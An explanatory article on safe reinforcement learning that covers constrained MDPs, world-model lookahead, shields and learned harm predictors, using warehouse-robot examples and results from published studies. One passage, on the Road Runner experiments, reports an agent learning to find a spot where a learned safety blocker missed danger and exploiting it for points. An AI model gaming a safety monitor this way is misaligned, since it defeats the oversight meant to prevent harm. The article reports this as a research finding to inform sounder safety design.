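# Model-based lookahead and learned harm predictors in AI agents

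## What does an agent need in order to check consequences before acting?

An AI agent with model-based lookahead predicts what an action will lead to before carrying it out. It tries a candidate action in a model of its surroundings and goes ahead only if the predicted result is acceptable. A learned harm predictor is narrower because it only has to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, or how much. Researchers have built such checks into robots and industrial controllers, and more recently into software agents that run on large language models.

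Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines safe reinforcement learning as the part of the field that deals explicitly with safety constraints, both while an agent is learning and after it is deployed.

### The parts of a decision problem

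The standard description of an agent's task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and load. An action is something the agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and the reward is a number the agent receives after each step that measures success at the task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

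A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent normally starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that these belong to the environment, and the agent sees only the samples its own actions produce. The same scheme fits a language-model agent, where the state is roughly the text and tool output the model has to work from, an action might be a click or a command, and the policy is the language model with its prompt.

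A single reward number mixes success with damage, so safety researchers use a separate number, called the cost, to record harm or broken safety rules.

### A robot with two routes

For example, a warehouse robot can carry goods across a building by two routes. The short route passes the edge of a loading dock and earns the robot 10 per trip. The long route earns it 8 and has no edge to fall from. On the short route, the robot falls once in 2,000 trips and loses 50,000 each time.

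The expected loss from a trip by the short route is 50,000 ÷ 2,000 = 25, so the trip's expected value is 10 − 25 = −15. The long route's expected value is 8, which is 23 higher, even though the short route gives a better result on 1,999 trips out of 2,000.

The comparison depends on a very small probability. The two routes break even if a fall happens once in 25,000 trips, since 50,000 ÷ 25,000 is 2, the difference in reward. A robot that estimates the risk at one in 30,000 will choose the short route without making any arithmetic error.

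An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions has to account for its own random moves. *RL q learning*, a chapter on basic algorithms, illustrates this with a cliff-walking exercise. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent also moves at random one time in ten. The Q-learning algorithm learns the path right along the edge, which would be best if the agent never moved at random, so it occasionally falls. Another algorithm, Sarsa, includes the random moves when it estimates a path's value, and learns a longer, safer path.

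### Limiting expected cost versus forbidding harm

With reward and cost apart, a designer can ask for as much reward as possible within a safety budget. This is the constrained MDP. Eitan Altman set out its theory in the 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as the study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In the simple form that appears in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, R is the total reward over those steps and C is the total cost. The problem is then:

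**maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d**

E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and d is the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both expectations under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. This matters for lookahead because a plan that meets the limit in the agent's model may still exceed it in the real environment.

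An expected-cost limit permits harm if it is rare or minor enough. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a controller that must keep a process below a maximum temperature. The constrained MDP gives only a statistical guarantee, so individual runs may still overheat as long as the average over many runs stays under the threshold.

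A stricter requirement is to keep the cost of every step below a ceiling. Zhao and colleagues study this problem and give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A limit on average cost is not enough there, because one early release breaks the glass. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes average and per-step limits from a chance constraint, which caps the probability of ever leaving the safe set of states. Another option is to limit the average cost over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent. This measure is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions it as a replacement for expected cost where rare, extreme events matter.

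The robot in the warehouse behaves quite differently under each of these requirements. In the table, each trip counts as one run, and the robot can choose among its routes at random.

| Requirement | What the reward-maximising robot does |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 30 per trip | Takes the short route every time |
| Expected cost at most 5 per trip | Takes the short route on one trip in five, for an average reward of 8.4 |
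| Average cost over the worst 1% of trips at most 30 | Takes the short route on about one trip in 83 |
| At most a 1% chance of any fall in 10,000 trips | Takes the short route 20 times in all |
| No fall, ever | Always takes the long route |

In the top row, the robot accepts 25 in expected cost to gain 2 in reward, yet it still satisfies its constraint. A constrained MDP only requires expected cost to stay within the limit d; it does not subtract cost from reward. Whoever sets d therefore decides how much harm the agent may cause for a small gain in reward.

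The ban in the bottom row is hard to apply, even to catastrophic harms. It is the same as setting d to zero, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if harm has no chance of happening. An agent with uncertain knowledge can seldom show that any useful action has exactly zero risk, so a robot that followed the ban literally might never start its task.

### Why trial and error comes too late

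Suppose the robot is model-free, meaning that it knows nothing about edges and learns only from the rewards and penalties it receives. On its first trips, it learns that the short route gives a reward of 10 and the long route gives 8, so it takes the short route. Nothing in its experience gives it a reason to change until its first fall, which comes after 2,000 short trips on average. By then it has earned 4,000 more than it would have on the long route, but the fall brings a penalty of 50,000.

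Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. They also found that an agent may return to catastrophic actions after learning to avoid them. In three Atari games, they heavily penalized agents for causing outcomes they had designated catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn by misbehaving. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the games.

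For Pong, the researchers traced the cause to forgetting. They counted how often a trained agent attempted dangerous moves while a separate program still blocked them. The normal agent made 0.012 attempts per episode. Removing the randomness from its choices raised the figure to 0.079, and freezing its learning as well reduced it to zero. Continued training had been overwriting what the agent had learned about the danger, and it had to encounter the danger again to relearn it. The networks were small by present standards, and the result shows that this failure can happen but doesn't establish how often it happens in newer systems.

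In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) reach a harsher conclusion about agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, every conceivable event will either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could no longer cause its own destruction. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. The theorem gives reason to doubt that enough exploration will eventually make an agent safe. It does not imply that the warehouse robot will be destroyed or incapacitated,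 because the robot doesn't need to master every possible world.

An agent can also have a low average error rate and a high chance of causing a catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that learning algorithms are usually designed to make the average loss per step shrink towards zero, which still allows any number of mistakes in total. An agent that errs on 100 of 10,000 steps, with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe at each error, acts correctly 99 per cent of the time, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 per cent. Plaut and colleagues therefore score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

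*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, since an untried action could lead anywhere. The agent needs some other source of information about danger, so the paper lets it ask a mentor and assumes that advice for one situation nearly holds for similar ones. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward.

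### World models, rollouts and horizons

An agent with a model of the world can also learn of a danger without suffering it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the way chemists know to avoid certain substances that no human has ever touched, because they understand how similar substances behave. A robot that has learned how wheels, ledges and gravity work in safe parts of the building could in principle predict the fall at the dock.

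A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works in two stages. It first compresses the history of observations and actions into a latent state, an internal description of the situation. For any candidate action, it then gives probabilities for the next latent state, along with the reward, the safety cost and events such as the end of the task. The agent can predict two steps ahead by feeding the predicted state back into the model with another action. A rollout is a sequence of steps simulated this way, and the horizon is the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

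Rollouts and the horizon both matter for safety even if the model is perfect. A single rollout of the short route ends well 1,999 times in 2,000, so the robot needs either very many rollouts or a model that outputs the probability of a fall directly. The horizon matters because the harmful decision may come long before the harm. Saunders and colleagues note that a Pong player who is about to lose a point often cannot save it, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. If the robot commits to the dock passage ten steps before the edge but looks only five steps ahead, its forecast at that point will not include the edge.

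### Four places where foresight can enter

An agent can use predictions about harm at several points, and many systems combine them.

- **Blocking an action.** A shield stands between the policy and the world, checks each proposed action against a safety requirement, and stops or replaces those that fail. When the robot's policy proposes the turn towards the dock, the shield substitutes the turn towards the long route.
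- **Scoring its harm.** A harm predictor attaches a number to the action, such as a one-in-2,000 chance of a fall, without simulating the trip. Some other part of the system has to act on the number. In one method that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent keeps drawing new actions from its policy until the predicted harm of one falls below a threshold.
- **Planning under a limit.** The agent rolls out several candidate plans in its world model, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds d, and picks the one with the most reward from the rest. The model stays in use for as long as the robot works.
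- **Training on imagined experience.** The policy practises inside the world model, where the robot can fall a thousand times without damage. Afterwards it may act without consulting the model at all.

The choice among them affects where the model's errors end up. A planner with a faulty model makes a new error each time it plans, but correcting the model fixes this at once. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy trained in imagination can keep the model's biases after the model is no longer used. They also list testing as a use, in which engineers run a finished policy through a world model without changing how the agent acts.

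Some language-model agents already plan this way. Van Duijn and colleagues describe WebDreamer, a web-browsing system in which a language model proposes several actions, simulates and scores the result of each, carries out the action with the best score, and then repeats the process. Its builders wanted better and more efficient web browsing, so using the same loop for safety would require scoring the results differently.

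### Skill at the task does not guarantee foresight about harm

An agent can perform its task very well without understanding the side effects of its actions. Wang and colleagues explain that two situations can look identical for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. Some successful world models learn only what they need to predict reward and choose moves, so they can leave out facts that matter for safety without getting any worse at the task.

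Compression is normally useful. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of trees in the background of a video game, which never move and have little to do with the value of any action, so a good model drops them. In the warehouse, a wet patch beside the dock might make no difference to delivery time on 1,999 trips out of 2,000, so a model trained to predict deliveries may well drop it too.

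## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

A shield applies a written safety rule, using its own model of how the surroundings can respond, so it does not depend on what the policy has learned about danger. The robot's delivery model may leave out the wet patch beside the dock, but an engineer can include it in the shield's model, which needs only the facts that matter for safety.

The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to agents that learn.

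### From a written rule to a set of allowed actions

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Building the shield takes five steps.

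1. The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) forbids an overflow. The formula G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps.
2. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the water level and valve setting at each step. Its state records the history that the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve last switched. Any sequence that breaks the rule sends it into an error state.
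3. The engineer supplies an abstract model of the tank. It covers only the water level and lists every change that could happen, without probabilities. If the valve is open at 50 litres, the next level can be anything from 50 to 52.
4. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. The agent picks actions, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst outcome the model permits. The program then finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the opponent does.
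5. In each state, the shield allows the actions that are certain to keep the game inside the winning region and blocks all others.

The finished shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. The tank is still safe at 94 litres, but after the valve opens there may be no way to prevent an overflow. Similarly, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

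Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given its model. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next.

They tested shields in grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and left the score unchanged. However, the conditions were favourable because the grid-world models were exact and, in Seaquest, the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator while the agent had only the screen image.

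### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from. A post-posed shield lets the agent pick freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

A shield that gives the agent a list of allowed actions needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing set of actions. A shield that corrects the agent's unsafe choices works with any learning algorithm (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*), though it can distort what the agent learns. It can also be added to a finished policy whose designers never planned for a shield.

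The distortion arises because the agent proposes one action and the shield carries out another. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes the short route, the shield substitutes the long one, and the robot receives a reward of 8. If the learning algorithm credits that reward to the short route, the robot may keep proposing it indefinitely. The algorithm can penalise the proposal instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still include unsafe actions. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training.

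An agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In one grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path.

### When no action is perfectly safe

The original construction treats any possible outcome as if an opponent could force it. It would block the warehouse robot's short route because a fall is possible, however unlikely. If every action carried some chance of harm, the winning region would be empty.

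*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the game with probabilities. In its main experiment, an agent plays Pac-Man and must avoid the ghosts. The researchers first watched ghosts in small mazes to estimate how the ghosts move. They then built an MDP that contains the positions of the players but not the dots or the score, which reduced the number of states for one maze from about 10^50 to 10^12. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in such a model, calculated the risk of each move over the next ten steps.

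Pranger and Könighofer write the risk of taking action a in state s as:

**risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)**

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and m(s′) is the lowest chance of harm that any policy could achieve from there in the remaining steps. The formula therefore assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this one action.

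Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk of any action in that state, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A higher δ makes the shield stricter.

Suppose the warehouse robot can go around some shelves, cut a corner or drive along the dock edge, with risks of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2 respectively. If δ is 0.95, the shield allows risks up to 0.001 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.00105, so the robot can only go around the shelves. A designer could instead apply the 0.95 to the chances of staying safe, which are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.8. The shield would then allow any action with at least 95 per cent of the best chance, or about 0.949, and would block only the dock edge.

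| Rule | Highest risk allowed | Around the shelves (0.001) | Cut the corner (0.01) | Along the edge (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare risks, δ = 0.95 | 0.00105 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Compare risks, δ = 0.05 | 0.02 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Compare chances of safety, 0.95 | 0.051 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Fixed limit of 0.005 | 0.005 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

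The two comparisons differ most when one action has no risk. Comparing risks then blocks every action with any risk, for any δ above zero, while comparing chances of safety still permits an action with a 5 per cent chance of harm. Both comparisons always leave at least one action open, whereas a fixed limit can block every action.

In the smallest Pac-Man maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent won a game, although the shielded one scored much higher. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, and the ghosts could surround the player over a longer period than that. Jansen and colleagues had reason to keep the horizon short, because errors in the learned ghost model accumulate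 over time and the chance of eventual capture is often 1 if the game never ends.

### How small permitted risks add up

A shield that checks one action at a time can permit a large total risk. If the robot cuts the corner 100 times, and each time carries an independent 1 per cent chance of harm, the chance of harm at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, even though each action met the shield's rule.

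The same thing happens on the short route past the dock, where each trip has a one-in-2,000 chance of a fall. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.001 per trip allows every trip, but over 10,000 trips the chance of at least one fall is above 99 per cent.

The risk formula does not account for this because it assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after the present action. At the next step, the agent takes another permitted risk, and the shield applies the same assumption. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a run of bad choices can make a violation likely. They consider assuming the worst behaviour instead, but this could leave the agent with too few permitted actions or none.

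*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield of this kind can both keep the total chance of harm within a limit and be maximally permissive. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two buildings, each with a shortcut that carries a 2 per cent risk of harm, and the total limit is 1 per cent. The shield can allow the shortcut in either building, which makes the total risk exactly 1 per cent, but allowing it in both would raise the total to 2 per cent. There is no single best shield, so someone has to decide in which building the robot may take the shortcut.

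*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the total risk of harm with a budget. The designer sets an overall limit ε and divides it into allowances for each step that add up to no more than ε. The agent has a task policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that minimises the chance of harm. At each step, the shield estimates how likely harm would be if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy. If the estimate is below the step's allowance, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

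Equal allowances can be very strict. A total limit of 5 per cent over 100 steps allows each step only 0.05 per cent, which rules out even the robot's route around the shelves. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also use a running budget. After each step, they subtract only that step's immediate risk from the budget, because subtracting the risk of everything that might follow would count the same danger repeatedly.

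With the true transition probabilities available, RECREG earned more reward in all four test environments than ProbShield, an earlier method in which the agent also chooses how to divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. In ColourBomb, where the required chance of safety was 99 per cent, RECREG scored 26.3 and stayed safe in 99.7 per cent of episodes, while ProbShield scored 19.0 and stayed safe in 98.5 per cent. In a media-streaming task with a 96 per cent requirement, RECREG stayed safe in 95.1 per cent of episodes, which is within sampling error of the target.

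### Choosing what to do instead

When a shield blocks an action, the agent needs a replacement. The simplest is a fixed response such as stopping, but an agent that stops whenever an action is blocked may never finish its task.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent in a small, open grid world and then placed obstacles across its usual path. The agent used Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns from both real experience and experience simulated in a learned model. It ran into the obstacles when it had no shield, while a shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping kept it safe but left it stuck in front of them.

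Their predictive shield checks whether the agent's policy is safe for the next N steps. If it isn't, the shield copies the agent's value estimates for nearby states and updates the copy by simulating many short trials with the safety check on. The agent then acts on the updated copy. With N = 0, the agent went round in a loop. With N = 1, it reached the goal in about 6 per cent more steps than the shortest safe path, and with N = 2 in about 5 per cent more. The extra step of lookahead raised the computing time per move from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

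Stopping was the better choice in another test, where a gate on the usual path opened at the third time step. The simple shield waited at the gate and happened to take the fastest route. It would have done badly if the gate had opened much later.

The backup policy also affects which actions a shield can allow. In RECREG, an action is acceptable only if the backup policy can probably keep the agent safe afterwards, so a better backup gives the task policy more actions to choose from. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that an earlier method, Recovery RL, can block actions from which the agent could have recovered, because it judges risk under the combined behaviour of both policies.

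### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model is correct, the rule is correct and a safe action is always available.

The model has to include everything that can happen. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won and the shield's guarantee no longer applies from that point. This convention is necessary because no shield can guard against arbitrary events, but it means that the proof no longer holds if, for example, a floor is more slippery than the model permits. The shield must also identify the current situation correctly. Pranger and Könighofer's software requires a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the safety model, and an error in that function has the same effect as an error in the model.

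The rule has to cover the harm people care about. A robot whose rule mentions only falls can push a pallet off the dock onto someone below without violating it. Model checking cannot detect the omission, because it checks only whether behaviour fits the rule as written.

The agent must have a safe action available at every step. If the agent starts in the winning region, the original shield ensures this by keeping it there. With a probabilistic shield, the agent can reach states in which every action exceeds the risk limit. Pranger and Könighofer call such states dangerous, and in them their shield allows the least unsafe actions, even if the lowest available risk is 30 per cent.

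The tool Tempest and its Python library, TempestPy, make shields much easier to install. A user supplies a safety model, a rule and a risk limit, and the library computes the risks once before training. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, shields with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 kept violations low from early in training. The unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in. The library can generate the safety model automatically for one family of grid worlds, but users have to build it themselves for other environments. The tool can handle only small state spaces because it stores every state separately.

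### Learning the model along the way

Several recent methods learn the model from experience, so they depend less on having a correct one at the start. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts the transitions it observes and uses the counts to estimate an interval for each probability. The intervals narrow as the counts grow, and the system recomputes its shield from them every 1,000 episodes.

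Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. A robust shield can also block safe actions that the agent hasn't tried, so the agent never collects the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on one step in twenty and choose at random among all actions. This helped the agent find better routes in two of five environments, but the shield no longer fully protects it during training.

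In an environment called gravity, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The results in the table are averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Agent in the gravity environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield with learned intervals, 100-step horizon | 8.27 | 4.0% |
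| Shield with learned intervals, 6-step horizon | 24.61 | 47.1% |

An agent that had to learn the probabilities earned less than half the reward of one that knew them, at about the same level of safety. Robust intervals did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route because less familiar routes had wider intervals and so looked more dangerous.

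Shielding with a learned model also requires a long enough horizon. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal safety guarantee using a learned model. The method uses sampled transitions to build a set of possible MDPs that contains the true one with a chosen confidence, such as 99 per cent. The shield permits only policies that are safe enough in every MDP in the set, so the guarantee holds with the same confidence during and after training.

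Such confidence can require a lot of data. When RECREG learns its model, Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to the number of states multiplied by (H/ε′)², where H is the horizon and ε′ is the margin of error in the risk estimate. For a ten-step horizon and a margin of 0.01, (H/ε′)² is a million. This is a worst-case bound, and the method met its safety target in most of their tests. But the requirement includes dangerous actions, so an agent that collected all the data itself would have to take them many times.

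*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that uses no transition model. The shield evaluates options, which are behaviours made up of several actions, such as driving to the next junction. A logical rule gives the chance that each action is safe. From observed journeys, a harm predictor learns the chance that a whole option will finish safely, which is the product of the single-step chances, averaged over possible journeys.

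The researchers tested the method in a simulated city where, on each step, the agent had a 30 per cent chance of being forced to repeat its last move. The method reduced violations by 75 per cent when the predictor learned during training, and by 98 per cent when it had learned beforehand, compared with a shield that judged one action at a time. The researchers supplied the options and assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise.

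This shield makes dangerous options less likely but does not forbid them. It multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the chance that the option is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy gives 60 per cent to an option with a 10 per cent chance of being safe and 40 per cent to one with a 99 per cent chance, the agent still chooses the more dangerous option about 13 per cent of the time.

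## How can an agent learn to predict harm?

Engineers train a harm predictor on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It learns from them which actions lead to harm, so nobody has to write a full safety model first, but it learns only about the kinds of harm that the labels record.

### Where the labels come from

The simplest source of harm labels is a sensor, such as a switch under the warehouse robot that records each fall as a 1 and every other step as a 0. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a predictor on this kind of yes-or-no signal in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, though the agent still has to fail a few times before the predictor can learn.

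A human can supply the label before the harm happens, by stopping the robot at the edge, but has to watch the whole time. Learning from logs of past accidents causes no new damage, but the logs cover only what has already gone wrong. A written rule, such as "within half a metre of the edge is unsafe", can label any situation, real or simulated, for which the agent has the right measurements. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) note that the same predictor can learn from any of these three sources, and they apply theirs to imagined rollouts before the agent acts.

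### One step ahead or all the way to harm

A one-step classifier estimates whether the proposed action is harmful in itself. It works well if the agent can still avoid the harm at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose such harms for their Atari experiments. In Pong, for example, one upward move keeps the paddle out of the forbidden zone.

For harm that becomes unavoidable earlier, a safety critic looks further ahead. It estimates the chance that the agent will ever reach harm if it takes the action and then follows its usual policy:

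**Q(s, a) = E[ c(s′) + (1 − c(s′)) · γ · Q(s′, a′) ]**

Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a in state s. The next state is s′, and c(s′) is 1 if harm occurs there and 0 if it doesn't. The policy then chooses the next action, a′. The discount factor γ sets how much later harm counts. With γ = 1, Q is the estimated probability of ever reaching harm.

The risk formula for probabilistic shields assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. A critic instead estimates the risk of following the agent's actual policy, so its estimates go out of date when the policy changes.

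Suppose the critic rates entering the dock passage at 0.02. The robot enters without falling, and its policy next chooses to drive along the edge, which the critic rates at 0.10. With γ = 0.9, the new target for the first action is 0 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. The critic moves its old estimate a tenth of the way towards the target:

**0.02 + 0.1 × (0.09 − 0.02) = 0.027**

The estimate rises even though no accident has happened, because the robot has reached a place the critic already rates as risky. If the robot had fallen, the target would have been 1 and the new estimate 0.118. Over many updates, high risk estimates spread backwards from the edge to the decisions that lead there. A neural network makes each update by adjusting its weights to shrink the gap between estimate and target.

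A critic with a low discount factor can give distant harm a score near zero. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) reports a discount factor of 0.7 for SQRL, the critic from *Learning to be Safe* (2020). At that value, a fall that is certain to happen on the tenth step scores 0.7⁹, or about 0.04, compared with 0.91 at a discount factor of 0.99.

### The first learned predictors

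*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to stop agents from forgetting past disasters. After each catastrophe, the system stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. A "fear model" learns to tell the two apart, and the agent receives a penalty for entering states that the model rates as dangerous. The system keeps the dangerous states in a separate store so that later experience can't displace them.

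In a toy game where the player earns more the closer it gets to a cliff, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while a standard agent kept falling periodically. The fear model's window, or number of stored steps, mattered a great deal. In a pole-balancing task, a short window sometimes meant the warning came only five moves before the pole fell, too late to prevent the fall, so the researchers extended the window to 20 moves. In the game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

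Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network on human judgement instead of recorded disasters. A person watched an agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. The network, called the "blocker", learned to imitate those decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of training. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand each. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

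In Road Runner, an agent trained with an earlier blocker could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. After 16 million frames, it found a spot in the top right corner where the blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker reduced deaths twentyfold. When an agent gains from a predictor's misses, it can learn to find them, so recall can be much lower against an agent that keeps learning than on recorded data.

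Human labels also take longer to collect when harm is rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate labelling time by multiplying the time per label, the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, catastrophic attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days of labelling.

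Bharadhwaj and colleagues returned to automatic failure signals but trained the critic to overestimate risk. Their training rule raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. A favoured action that the agent has seldom tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from the data alone. Before each move, the agent samples 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

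In simulated robot tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Quite a few failures still occurred when the researchers set the permitted failure rate to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* adds that the critic is pessimistic only on average, so it can still underestimate the risk in a particular state.

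*Recovery RL* (2020) learns about danger from existing data before the agent starts its task. Like the later RECREG, it then pairs a task policy with a backup policy. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of earlier methods in simulation and 3 times better on a physical robot.

### Keeping a table of past mistakes

All these predictors generalise from examples, so they can misjudge even a situation that has already caused harm. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) avoid this by storing each catastrophic action in a table with the state in which it happened. Their system, ShieldPPO, adds the table to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and forbids each stored action in that state, so the agent makes each mistake at most once.

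ShieldPPO was tested in a grid world where hidden lava sometimes covers some of the tiles. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping in lava. ShieldPPO was the only algorithm to converge on the best policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Two versions of a more cautious algorithm made fewer mistakes overall than ShieldPPO, but only because their agents hardly moved.

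A table is also easy to share. When ten agents used a common table, they reached the best policy about ten times sooner than agents with separate tables. Warehouse robots could share a table too, so that after one robot fell, the others would avoid the same fall.

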